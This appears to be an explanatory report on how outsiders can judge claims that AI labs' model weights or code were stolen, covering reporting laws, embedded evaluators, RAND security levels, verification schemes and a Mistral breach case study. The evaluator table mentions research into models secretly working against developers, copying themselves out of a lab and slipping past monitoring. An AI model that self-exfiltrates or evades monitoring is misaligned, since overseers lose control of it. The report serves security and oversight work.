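The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The consequences that make an incident serious include death, serious harm to health, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property. A lawyer could argue either way about whether stolen weights count as serious harm to property.

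The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is much clearer. Its signatories have five days to send the AI Office a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, even if no one has been hurt. The Code gives exfiltration of weights as an example of such a breach. Signatories must send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

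Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral AI signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. A company that hasn't signed must still obey the Act, but it can more easily argue that a theft alone is not a serious incident. The Code is less clear about source code than about weights.

European reports are confidential too. The Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, and neither the Act nor the Code makes the AI Office publish individual reports.

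### What listed companies owe investors

The main exception to this secrecy is a rule from the SEC, the US markets regulator, meant to inform investors. Listed companies use Form 8-K to announce important events publicly. Under Item 1.05 of the form, a company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, which means that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the business.

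The rule covers code as well as weights because it is based on how important the theft is to investors. That importance depends partly on the company's size. Losing one model could be a disaster for a lab that sells little else but immaterial to a conglomerate that earns most of its money from advertising.

The reporting deadline runs from when the company decides the incident is material, which may be well after it discovers the incident. The company must decide without unreasonable delay, but working out what a thief took can reasonably take weeks.

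The rule's future is uncertain. In May 2025 five banking groups asked the SEC to scrap it, in a request listed on the SEC's *Joint Petition for Rulemaking* page. In January 2026 the SEC's chairman began a wholesale review of company disclosure rules, according to Jones Day's *SEC Chairman Atkins Signals Regulation S-K Overhaul* (2026). That April, financial industry groups were still pressing for changes to cybersecurity disclosure in SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026). The rule was evidently in place then, but an outsider should check that it still applies before drawing conclusions from a missing filing.

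A privately held lab normally has no duty to file a Form 8-K until it lists its shares. A lab preparing to list must publish a prospectus containing the facts that matter to investors. It can submit drafts to the SEC confidentially, but must make them public at least 15 days before it starts formally marketing the shares to investors. If the lab's weights have been stolen and the prospectus omits this, investors may be able to sue.

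A prospectus may therefore be the first document in which a private lab has a strong legal reason to admit an old theft. But if it warns only that hackers "could" steal the lab's models, readers would learn no more from it than they did from Unisys's warning.

### Bills that would count the theft itself

Two bills introduced in Congress in 2026 would drop the injury condition. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers unauthorised access to, or exfiltration of, a frontier model's weights, whether or not harm follows. A developer would have 72 hours from forming a reasonable belief that this had happened to send a confidential report to the Department of Commerce. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports too. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in a House committee.

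The other bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), goes further and covers attempted thefts that had a credible prospect of success. It also covers near misses, where only luck prevented an incident that could have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety. Developers would have seven days to tell the Department of Commerce, which would then inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs. The bill's definition of weights includes other "internal artifacts" sufficient to reproduce a model. A lawyer might argue that a complete set of training code and data qualifies, but the code taken in an ordinary theft probably wouldn't.

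A third bill, from the U.S. Senate (2026), lists "model theft or extraction attacks" among the techniques that can exploit a security vulnerability in an AI system. A vulnerability is a weakness rather than an incident, so this definition alone wouldn't require a lab to report that somebody had stolen its model.

The FRONTIER Act would also override the three state laws on incident reporting, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. This would improve the reporting of stolen weights, since the federal rule would cover thefts that the state laws don't.

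A separate 2022 federal law, CIRCIA, will require companies in critical industries to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours. It could cover a serious theft from a large lab, depending on how the final rules define those industries. The requirement begins only when those rules take effect, and CISA postponed them from October 2025 to May 2026. CIRCIA reports are also exempt from public-records requests.

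The table compares the main rules. The last two rows are bills, and the Illinois row follows the earlier version of SB 315.

| Rule | Stolen weights | Stolen code | Deadline | Who receives the report | What gets published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Only if death or injury results | No | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
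| New York RAISE Act | Only if death or injury results | No | 72 hours after determination or reasonable belief | Department of Financial Services | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Only if death or injury results | No | 72 hours after reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2029 |
| EU AI Act and Code | Yes, for companies that signed the Code | Unclear | 5 days after becoming aware | AI Office | No individual reports |
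| SEC rule | Yes, if material to a listed company | Yes, if material | 4 business days after deciding it is material | Everyone | The filing itself |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | No | 72 hours after reasonable belief | Department of Commerce | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2028 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Yes, including credible attempts | Probably not | 7 days after knowledge or reasonable belief | Department of Commerce, which tells congressional leaders | Nothing |

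The yearly summaries go to lawmakers, and officials must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. Because so few companies train frontier models, officials may have to leave out a lot to avoid identifying one of them.

### One theft under every rule

Suppose a Californian lab discovers on Monday 1 March 2027 that somebody has copied the weights of its best public model. The lab sells the model in New York, Illinois and Europe, and it has signed the EU's Code. Nobody has been hurt, and nobody has offered the weights for sale on a forum.

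The lab does not have to report to California, New York or Illinois. It must report to the AI Office in Brussels by 6 March, but that report is confidential. If the lab is privately held, an outsider learns nothing through these rules.

If the lab is listed, it has to decide whether the theft is material. If it decides on Monday 8 March that it is, a public filing is due by Friday 12 March, eleven days after the discovery. If the lab reasonably needs until 29 March to decide, the deadline moves to 2 April. Outsiders would probably first learn of the theft from this filing.

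If the two House bills were already in force, the lab would also have to report the theft to the Department of Commerce, by 4 March under the FRONTIER Act and by 8 March under the AI Incident Reporting Act. Under the second bill, the department would have to tell the congressional leaders within 48 hours if the theft posed an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm, and otherwise within 30 days. An outsider would still see no official record until the department's yearly summary, which might reveal that someone had stolen a model's weights but wouldn't name the lab.

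Now suppose the police tell the lab on 1 September that criminals used the stolen model in an attack that injured someone. The theft has now resulted in bodily injury, so the lab must report it to New York by 4 September and to California by 16 September. These reports are also secret, so the first official hint an outsider gets might be an anonymous entry in a state summary in 2028.

For the six months before the injury, the private lab could truthfully have told reporters that it "had no critical safety incidents under California law", and most readers would have thought this meant its weights were safe.

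### When a missing report means something

The absence of a report is evidence against a theft only if a real theft would probably have led to a report that the outsider could see. For that to happen, the lab has to notice the theft, the law has to cover it, the lab has to comply, and somebody has to publish the report.

Suppose an outsider gives a 10% chance to a claim that someone has stolen a publicly traded lab's weights. Suppose also that, if the claim is true, there is a 60% chance that the lab would notice the theft, a 70% chance that it would then judge the theft material, and a 90% chance that it would then file within a month. The chance of a filing within a month is then about 38% if the claim is true, so a month without one has a likelihood ratio of 0.62 and lowers the estimate from 10% to about 6.5%. If the lab is private and nobody has been hurt, almost no real theft would lead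 to a public report, so the ratio is about 1 and the estimate stays at 10%.

If a company has filed nothing by the day after a forum post alleges a theft, that is almost no evidence either way, because even an honest company would still be investigating.

California's first yearly summary is due from 1 January 2027. If it mentions no stolen weights, that will mean only that no lab reported a theft that hurt somebody. Weights may still have been stolen in 2026.

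A similar summary under the FRONTIER Act would be much more useful, even without names. Suppose labs notice 60% of thefts and report 90% of those, or 54% overall. A count of zero would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.46, which would lower a 2% estimate of theft at any covered lab to 0.9%. Anonymity wouldn't matter for a count of zero, which applies to every lab, but if the count were one, outsiders couldn't tell which lab had been robbed. Officials might also have left out a case to protect national security.

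The state laws can make a lab's public denials slightly more believable. SB 53 bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they carry out their published safety plans, which must describe how they protect unreleased weights. A lab that knew such weights had been stolen would take a legal risk by claiming that those protections had worked. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so it doesn't apply to a lab that never noticed the theft.

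News that regulators have received a report can also mislead, because the report may not have come from the lab. California and New York both accept reports from the public, so anyone, including the hacker, can file one. In November 2023 the ransomware gang AlphV complained to the SEC that the software company MeridianLink had failed to disclose the gang's own attack, although the disclosure rule had not yet taken effect.

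Confidential reports may still leak, because many people can end up reading them. California's officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. A source who has seen the lab's own filing gives a reporter much better evidence than one who has heard rumours, provided the reporter makes clear that the lab wrote the filing.

### Arguments for keeping reports secret

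If a lab hasn't yet fixed the vulnerability that a thief used, a detailed public report could help other attackers find it. But the lab can disclose that its weights were stolen without explaining how, and the SEC's rule already lets companies leave out technical details that would interfere with their response. Even a limited disclosure would alert other criminals that the lab's defences had failed once, and might attract buyers for the stolen copy.

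Secrecy can also help the police, since a thief who learns that the lab has noticed may destroy evidence. The SEC's rule lets a company delay disclosure if the US attorney general finds that it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. According to a summary on LexBlog, the banking groups argued that this process is complex and narrow, and that it interferes with investigations. They also argued that public disclosure conflicts with confidential reporting meant to protect critical infrastructure and warn potential victims. Making it easier to delay publication would address much of this criticism. Police requests also seem to have played little part in decisions to withhold the attacks described earlier.

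False alarms are a more serious problem when labs must report within 72 hours. Hugging Face, for example, was still guessing wrongly about its intruder when it published its first notice. Outsiders would probably treat a legally required report as confirmation of a theft, so a mistaken one could badly damage a lab that had lost nothing. A regulator could avoid most of this harm by publishing the report only after the lab had finished investigating. The state laws already allow labs to amend their first reports.

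Companies may also report more honestly if nobody can use the report against them. The AI Incident Reporting Act would keep reports out of most legal proceedings against the lab that filed them. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* compares this kind of arrangement to aviation, where people who promptly report their own near misses almost always escape punishment. But aviation also has crash investigators who can demand documents. The essay notes that the FRONTIER Act would give officials no such power, so they would have to rely on what the lab chose to tell them. The AI Incident Reporting Act, by contrast, would let the Department of Commerce demand records and testimony to check whether a lab had complied.

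Most of these are good reasons to delay publication or leave out technical details, but not to hide the theft permanently. The case for lasting secrecy is strongest when the thief is a foreign government. If intelligence agencies are watching what that government does with the stolen model, an announcement could make them lose their access, even years later.

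## Outside checks that could confirm or refute a theft

Outsiders will rarely see a lab's confidential report of a theft. An independent reviewer could examine the lab's records and publish a conclusion, but nobody does this routinely yet. Independent evaluators began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in autumn 2026, mainly to study how the labs' models behave. Security auditors can check how well a lab protects its weights. The most direct checks on a theft claim are still proposals.

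### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has unusually wide access at Anthropic, which announced this on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR's six-member team has company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The team can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Сизов's Ukrainian article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), which quotes the announcement.

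METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto these assessments, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Redactions can still remove much of a report's evidence. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the lab's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it described in October, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe what it had to leave out. A METR report on a theft might similarly state plainly that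 someone had copied a model, but include none of the logs that would let readers check the claim.

"Incidents" could include a theft, but METR's team is there to assess the risks of Anthropic's models, not to search network logs for intruders. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise matters alongside their access. A theft inquiry would need expertise in computer forensics.

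OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four outside assessors. Depending on the task, they may see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to the passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). The tasks below come from those passages and from two of the assessors' announcements, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

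| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | What it might reveal about a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months investigating whether models secretly work against their developers | An attempt by a model to copy itself out of the lab |
| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and plans to test its monitoring of models | Similar attempts, and gaps in the monitoring |
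| Transluce | Spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | Very little |
| Goodfire | Studies the inner workings of models during training | Very little |

None of these tasks includes investigating a theft by a person, so if all four assessors finish and report no problems, an outsider will have learned almost nothing about whether a hacker copied the weights.

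The publishing rules could also keep evidence of a theft out of Apollo's report. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee told Apollo that someone had stolen a model, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm something, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the findings, so readers should look for such notes.

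NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the access at OpenAI appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits might prevent Apollo from answering even the questions it was there to study.

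*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, is too close socially to the people it evaluates, and keeps its authority only as long as Anthropic allows. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Such ties could easily soften a judgement about whether a risk is acceptable, but they seem less likely to make METR hide a theft it knew about. Anthropic's power to end the arrangement is more worrying, although outsiders would be suspicious if METR suddenly left during a theft scare.

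For now, the evaluators' silence is weak evidence against a theft. If only one real theft in ten would lead an evaluator to publish something within a few months, hearing nothing would lower belief in a claim from 10% to about 9%.

A lab that wanted to rebut a false claim could ask evaluators already working on site to examine it, with help from forensic specialists. METR and Redwood Research set a partial precedent when they corrected OpenAI's first explanation of the Hugging Face attack.

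### Audits against RAND's five levels

Security auditors assess how hard it would be to steal from a lab, not whether anyone has done so. RAND's 2024 report on model weights defines five security levels that auditors can use, each based on the attackers a lab at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers | Resources, up to about |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
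| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies on ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable agencies on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

An audit against these levels is a lot of work. Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct attack methods in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. The detailed requirements for the highest level, in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), are still a first version. Labs do not generally publish their levels, and the speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, could offer only a personal estimate. Illinois will require independent audits of large developers from 2028, but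 the law does not require auditors to use RAND's scale.

A good audit should change an outsider's starting estimate of how likely a theft claim is to be true. Suppose someone would normally give a forum seller's claim a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. Trustworthy auditors then find that the lab's defences would stop nine out of ten intruders who would otherwise have succeeded. True claims against this lab should be a tenth as common, but liars can make false ones as easily as before. The odds therefore fall to 1 to 90, or about 1%.

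The audit can't settle the claim, because this seller may be the one intruder in ten who got through. If he posts a file that is a million times more likely to appear when such a claim is true than when it is false, the odds become about 11,000 to 1 in his favour, whatever the auditors wrote.

An audit in March can't rule out a copy made in January, and a lab that passes at SL3 on RAND's scale may still be vulnerable to a foreign intelligence agency. The attacker resources the scale assumes for each level may also be going out of date, since three Hacktron researchers, with help from AI, reached OpenAI's private code in less than 72 hours.

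Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to steal code and research methods. They proposed a separate set of five protection levels for these because strong protection for weights may not extend to code and methods.

### What a lab could prepare in advance

Most of the proposed checks would have a lab put something on record before anyone claims a theft, so that it can't change its story afterwards. The last check in the table, an independent board, would start work after an incident.

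| Check | What it could confirm | What it could refute | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment to the weights | That a particular file is the lab's model | That the file is the lab's model, after a full comparison | Minutes of computing per version, and a trusted examiner |
| Lodged fingerprint | That a suspect model descends from the lab's | Very little | Some extra training, and safe storage of the secrets |
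| Records of outgoing data | That a large, unexplained transfer took place | That terabytes left over a recorded connection | Storage, and independent recording equipment |
| Output verification | That the lab's service runs the model it committed to | That the lab committed to a dummy file | A great deal of computing for each answer checked |
| Independent board | That an intrusion happened, and perhaps how | The lab's public account of it | Months of expert work |

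### A commitment to the weights

A cryptographic commitment is a short string that fixes the contents of a file without revealing them. To make one, a lab could divide its weights into pieces and calculate a checksum for each. It would then keep combining the checksums in pairs until only one was left, mix in a secret random number, and publish the result, which might be 32 bytes long.

If a file leaks later, the lab gives the secret number to a trusted examiner, who repeats the calculation on the leaked file. If the result matches the published string, the file is an exact copy. The examiner does not need to see the lab's own weights.

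The secret number keeps thieves' customers from doing the same calculation. Without it, the lab would be helping anyone who sold its stolen model prove to buyers that it was genuine.

Combining the checksums in pairs lets the examiner check a small sample. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would divide into 1.56 million one-megabyte pieces. To link one piece to the published string, the examiner would need only the secret number and 21 other checksums, which total 672 bytes. Any unbroken two-megabyte stretch of the file contains at least one whole piece, so a seller could prove he had genuine material without handing over much of it.

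A mismatch shows only that the file isn't an exact copy, since the thief may have compressed or retrained the model. The examiner would then have to visit the lab, check that the lab's own weights match the commitment, and compare them with the leaked file using a test that tolerates such changes, like the one by Zhu and colleagues. The commitment prevents the lab from substituting a different model.

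A dishonest lab could commit to a worthless file from the start, so that its real model would never match. It could also refuse to cooperate, though that would be suspicious. Labs save many versions of a model during training, so a thief might have taken one the lab hadn't committed to. Committing to every version would not take long, since calculating the checksums for a model the size of Kimi K3 takes about 13 minutes at two gigabytes per second.

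Even a perfect match wouldn't show how the file got out. The source could be a hacker, an employee or a business partner with a legitimate copy.

### A fingerprint held by somebody else

A commitment doesn't help if the suspect company offers only a chat service and never releases its files. In that case, the lab could plant a fingerprint in its model, in the form of secret questions with set answers, and give these to a third party. The third party would check that the lab's model gave those answers and that unrelated models didn't.

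Several secret questions are much better than one, because the test can still work if some fail. Suppose the lab lodges ten, and an unrelated model has a one in 1,000 chance of giving each secret answer. If retraining wipes out half of the answers, the stolen model still gives the other five. The chance that an unrelated model would give five or more is about one in four trillion.

A lab could abuse the scheme to frame a rival by asking the rival's model thousands of odd questions, picking those with distinctive answers and submitting them as its own secrets. The third party can prevent this by accepting as evidence only fingerprints that the lab submitted before the rival's model was released. A lab that wanted to be able to disown a leaked model might instead submit questions that don't work, so the third party should test them when it receives them.

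The secret questions and answers need protection. Anyone who obtained them could train a cheap public model on the answers and sell it as the stolen one. A thief who learned the questions could block them. The operator of a suspect service sees every question the tester asks, so the third party should keep some in reserve.

### Records of what left the network

Because weights are so large, records of outgoing traffic could help test a claim that someone copied them. Equipment at the edge of the lab's network would record when each machine sent data outside, where the data went and how much was sent. Each record would include a checksum of the previous one, much as Git commits do, and the lab would send the latest checksum to an outside party every hour so that the lab couldn't quietly rewrite old records.

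Suppose a seller says he downloaded a 1.56-terabyte model directly from the lab's servers in May. If the servers holding the model sent only 50 gigabytes outside the lab that month, he can't have downloaded the whole model directly from them.

A slow theft is harder to rule out. Spread over 180 days, 1.56 terabytes is about 8.7 gigabytes a day. A service that sends a billion three-kilobyte answers a day sends three terabytes, so the theft would add only 0.3% to its traffic. Code is far easier to hide, because the 20 megabytes of Claude Code would equal about half a second of that service's traffic. An employee who takes the files out on a disk leaves no network record.

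The chain of checksums protects existing records, but a dishonest lab could avoid creating others. To guard against this, an independent company could run the equipment or compare the lab's totals with those of its internet provider. The records also reveal the layout of the lab's network, so whoever stores them becomes a target for hackers.

### Matching the answers to the model

Outsiders could catch a lab that had committed to a dummy file if they could link its service's answers to the commitment. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how a provider can commit to a model and then prove cryptographically that each answer came from it. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prototype took about 39 minutes to commit to a 400-billion-parameter model.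 Running the model with proofs took roughly 72 to 94 times as much computation as running it normally.

A lab wouldn't have to prove every answer if the checker picked which ones to prove at random, after the lab had sent them. At the lower figure, proving one answer in 1,000 would add about 7% to the lab's computing bill.

These proofs can't detect a theft, because copying a model doesn't change the original's answers. But they would assure someone comparing a leaked model with the lab's service that the lab hadn't quietly replaced its model. A lab could still leave its unreleased models out of the scheme, and a thief may want those most. A thief who runs a stolen copy privately also has no reason to produce these proofs.

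### A board that investigates incidents

The closest precedent for an independent board is the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts created under a 2021 presidential order. In 2023 it began reviewing how Chinese hackers had used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read senior American officials' email. That September, Microsoft said the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a file a computer saves when a program fails. The board learned that Microsoft had found no crash dump containing the key. Microsoft corrected its statement in March 2024, shortly before the board published its report.

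Without the board, outsiders might have kept believing an explanation that had no evidence. But even with Microsoft's cooperation, the board could not establish how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

The board had no power to demand documents, so a less cooperative company could have withheld the most damaging ones. A skilled thief could also have deleted logs before anyone started looking, and some records would have expired during the review, which took more than half a year. Board members from the private sector may work for the company's competitors, which gives the company a reason to hold back secrets and question the findings.

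The board also depended on political support. The Department of Homeland Security disbanded it in January 2025, while the board was investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. A board for AI incidents would be more durable if a law set its members' terms and gave it the power to obtain evidence.

### Why "nothing was taken" is so hard to prove

An examiner needs only one good match to prove that a file is genuine, and doesn't have to know who took it, when or how. Proving that nothing was taken is harder, because investigators have to rule out every route out of the lab over the whole period, including routes nobody thought to record.

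Suppose a search of the lab's records would catch 95% of thefts that used a recorded route, but one theft in ten uses an unrecorded route. The search would then catch about 86% of all thefts, and finding nothing would lower the probability that a claim is true from 10% to 1.6%. Even a perfect search of the same records would lower it only to 1.1%. A second auditor searching those records would also miss thefts that used unrecorded routes.

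The theft of research methods is even harder to check. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. An honest lab might be able to show that no full copy of its weights crossed a particular connection in May, but not that nobody learned how it trains its models.

Careful investigators word their conclusions to match their evidence. METR (2026) described two security incidents of its own, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. After investigating with its security consultants, METR wrote that "we believe no sensitive information was accessed".

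A falsely accused lab may therefore do better to challenge the claimant than to prove that nothing left its systems. If it has published a commitment, it can invite him to send two megabytes of the weights to the examiner. A seller who had the weights could easily do this, but one who was lying would have no matching data to send.

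## One claim followed day by day: Mistral AI, May 2026

In May 2026 the hacking group TeamPCP offered to sell about 450 private code repositories belonging to Mistral AI, the French lab, without posting a sample. Most of the useful evidence about the claim appeared within four days.

An outsider has to judge separately whether someone got into Mistral's private systems, whether they copied internal code, and whether they took anything really valuable. The last covers the weights of an unreleased model and "core code", the programs Mistral depends on to train and run its models. The probabilities below are illustrative judgements, and another careful reader could choose different ones.

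### 11–12 May: poisoned packages

The story began with a supply-chain attack, in which hackers put malicious code into software that other people install. Tom's Hardware, citing the security firm Aikido, reported that malicious versions of TanStack's web components began to appear at about 19:20 UTC on Monday 11 May. A worm called Mini Shai-Hulud stole developers' credentials and used them to infect more software.

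The worm reached Mistral's packages on npm, a public registry for JavaScript software, at 22:45. The registry removed them at 01:53 the next morning, according to GitLab's *GHSA-jgg6-4rpr-wfh7* (2026). A poisoned version of Mistral's Python package was also available for about three hours that night.

Customers install these packages to connect their programs to Mistral's models, so the immediate danger was to customers. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026), an advisory first published on 12 May, explains that the npm versions were harmless because their malicious code called a file that didn't exist. The malicious code in the Python version worked, and stole credentials from Linux computers.

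The poisoned packages made it much more plausible that somebody had stolen Mistral's code, but they didn't show that anybody had. Mistral acknowledged that the attack had involved a developer's device. The worm collected GitHub access tokens and had got into some of OpenAI's private repositories in the same attack. However, Mistral wrote that it had "no indication that Mistral infrastructure was compromised". The worm had also poisoned hundreds of packages, and most of their owners presumably didn't lose their private code.

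On that evidence, an outsider might have given a 50% chance that someone had got into Mistral's private systems, a 30% chance that they had copied internal code, and an 8% chance that they had taken weights or core code.

### 13–14 May: a list of names

TeamPCP's offer probably appeared on 13 or 14 May. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack*, listed under 14 May, describes the post as a few hours old and refers to a report from the day before.

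The seller wanted $25,000 for about 5 gigabytes of code and promised to sell it to only one buyer. The price was negotiable, and Mistral could buy the files itself. If nobody bought them within a week, TeamPCP would publish them for free.

Hackread reproduced 24 file names from the post. A forger could easily have invented some of them, such as "mistral-inference-internal" and "mistral-finetune-internal", by adding "-internal" to the names of Mistral's public repositories. The name "pfizer-rfp-2025", which looks like a bid to win work from the drug company Pfizer, is more specific, but only Mistral and Pfizer could say whether it was real.

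The size was believable for code, since 5 gigabytes divided among 450 repositories is about 11 megabytes each. It was far too small for a leading model. Mistral Large 4, released in October, has a trillion parameters, according to Begeek's *Avec Le Chonk, Mistral place le contrôle des données au premier plan* (2026). Even at half a byte per parameter, its weights would fill 500 gigabytes. A small model could have fitted, but the seller didn't claim to have any weights, and he had good reason to mention them if he did.

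The post told buyers to confirm the seller's identity using notes that TeamPCP had left in earlier attacks. This check could show that the account belonged to the group, but not that the group had Mistral's files.

Suppose TeamPCP was four times as likely to make this offer if it had copied Mistral's code as if it hadn't. A higher ratio would be hard to defend without a sample, especially as news of the poisoned packages had given the group a good opportunity to bluff. A ratio near 1 seems too low, because a group that wants repeat customers could lose them by cheating them.

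The 10% starting point suggested earlier for unknown sellers doesn't apply here, because it already takes the seller's post into account.

### 14 May: Mistral's two accounts

Mistral updated its advisory on 14 May, marking the investigation as closed and stating that there had been "no impact on Mistral global infrastructure". The advisory didn't mention the repositories. Apostol's *TeamPCP Claims Mistral AI Breach* states that it did not verify the group's claim.

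At about the same time, Mistral gave the news site BleepingComputer a more revealing statement. According to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, Mistral confirmed that the criminals had compromised a "codebase management system" but stressed that the affected data was not part of its core code repositories. It also denied that anyone had compromised its hosted services, user data, or research and testing environments.

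The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because a system for managing a company's code sounds like part of its infrastructure. Both could be true if another company hosted the code, or if "global infrastructure" meant only the servers that run Mistral's models. The advisory's main purpose was to tell customers which packages to remove, which may be why it left out the repositories. Still, someone who read only the advisory would have believed that TeamPCP had probably made up its entire claim.

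Mistral's admission deserves much more trust than the reassurances around it, as with OpenAI's notice about the same attack. If Mistral had believed that nobody had copied anything, it too would have had a good reason to say so. Instead, it described which data was affected.

Suppose a lab that had lost only less important code would be four times as likely to give this statement as a lab that had an intrusion but lost nothing, or one that had lost core code or weights. A lab with no intrusion would hardly ever give it. The table splits the 12 May estimate among these four outcomes and multiplies each share by its assumed ratio.

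| What happened | Chance on 12 May | After the offer | After the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody got into private systems | 50 | × 1 = 50 | × 1/20 = 2.5 |
| Someone got in but copied no code | 20 | × 1 = 20 | × 1 = 20 |
| They copied internal code, but nothing core | 22 | × 4 = 88 | × 4 = 352 |
| They took core code or weights | 8 | × 4 = 32 | × 1 = 32 |
| Total | 100 | 190 | 406.5 |

Dividing each number by its column total gives the probabilities. For example, after the offer, the chance that someone had copied internal code was (88 + 32) ÷ 190, or 63%. The ranges in the next table show the results of starting from a lower or higher estimate on 12 May and using the same ratios.

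| Evidence so far | Someone got in | Internal code taken | Weights or core code taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned packages and first advisory | 50% (25–75%) | 30% (10–50%) | 8% (2–20%) |
| TeamPCP's offer | 74% (42–90%) | 63% (31–80%) | 17% (6–32%) |
| Mistral's statement | 99% (98% or more) | 94% (88–96%) | 8% (5–14%) |

Mistral's statement changed the estimates most. It made an intrusion almost certain and made it very likely that somebody had taken code, but it returned the chance of a more serious theft to its 12 May level. The poisoned packages mattered nearly as much, because without them the offer would have been another unsupported forum post.

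The ratio of 4 for the offer is easy to dispute. Before Mistral's statement, halving it would have lowered the chance that code was stolen from 63% to 46%, and doubling it would have raised the chance to 77%. After the statement, halving it gives 90% and doubling it gives 97%, so the exact ratio hardly matters.

The estimate for core code is less certain because it depends on how much weight Mistral's denial deserves, and Mistral didn't define "core". TeamPCP said it had code for training and running models, and a repository called "mistral-finetune-internal" sounds fairly important. If we give the denial a ratio of 2 instead of 4, the chance that someone took core code or weights rises from 8% to 15%. With a ratio of 8, it falls to 4%.

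Most of that 8% is for core code. The chance that TeamPCP had a leading model's weights should be well below 1%, given the size of the archive and the fact that the seller didn't mention weights.

### 19–20 May: GitHub confirms a bigger claim

Five or six days after the Mistral offer, TeamPCP claimed to have about 4,000 of GitHub's private repositories. The listing surfaced on 19 May, according to trackr.live's blog post *TeamPCP Claims a 4,000-Repo GitHub Source Code Sale*, which distinguished the unverified sale from the group's well-documented earlier attacks.

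Outsiders could use Mistral's admission to make a better starting estimate for this new claim. By the earlier method, one checked claim that proved true raises a 10% estimate to 18%. Someone who considered TeamPCP an established gang might have started at 50%, or five true claims out of ten, and would have moved to 55%.

The higher figure seems closer to right. TeamPCP had already tampered with widely used programs, including LiteLLM and the security scanner Trivy, so there was little doubt about its skill. But counting each of those attacks as another true claim would go too far, because the count would leave out the group's failures.

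Outsiders didn't have to rely on the starting figure for long. GitHub said the same day that it was investigating unauthorised access to its internal repositories (The Hacker News, 2026), and soon put the number of repositories at about 3,800. CPO Magazine traced the break-in to Nx Console, an add-on for a popular code editor, which hackers had briefly poisoned the day before GitHub disclosed the breach. By 20 May TeamPCP was asking $95,000 for the files, according to Hackread.

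Adding GitHub raises the estimates for TeamPCP's next claim of a break-in to 25% and 58%. That record is mainly relevant to claims about stolen code rather than stolen weights.

GitHub's reply was also the first real test of whether TeamPCP counted honestly, and the group's number turned out to be nearly right. That makes its much smaller figure of 450 Mistral repositories more believable, but Mistral never gave a number, so the figure still comes only from the seller.

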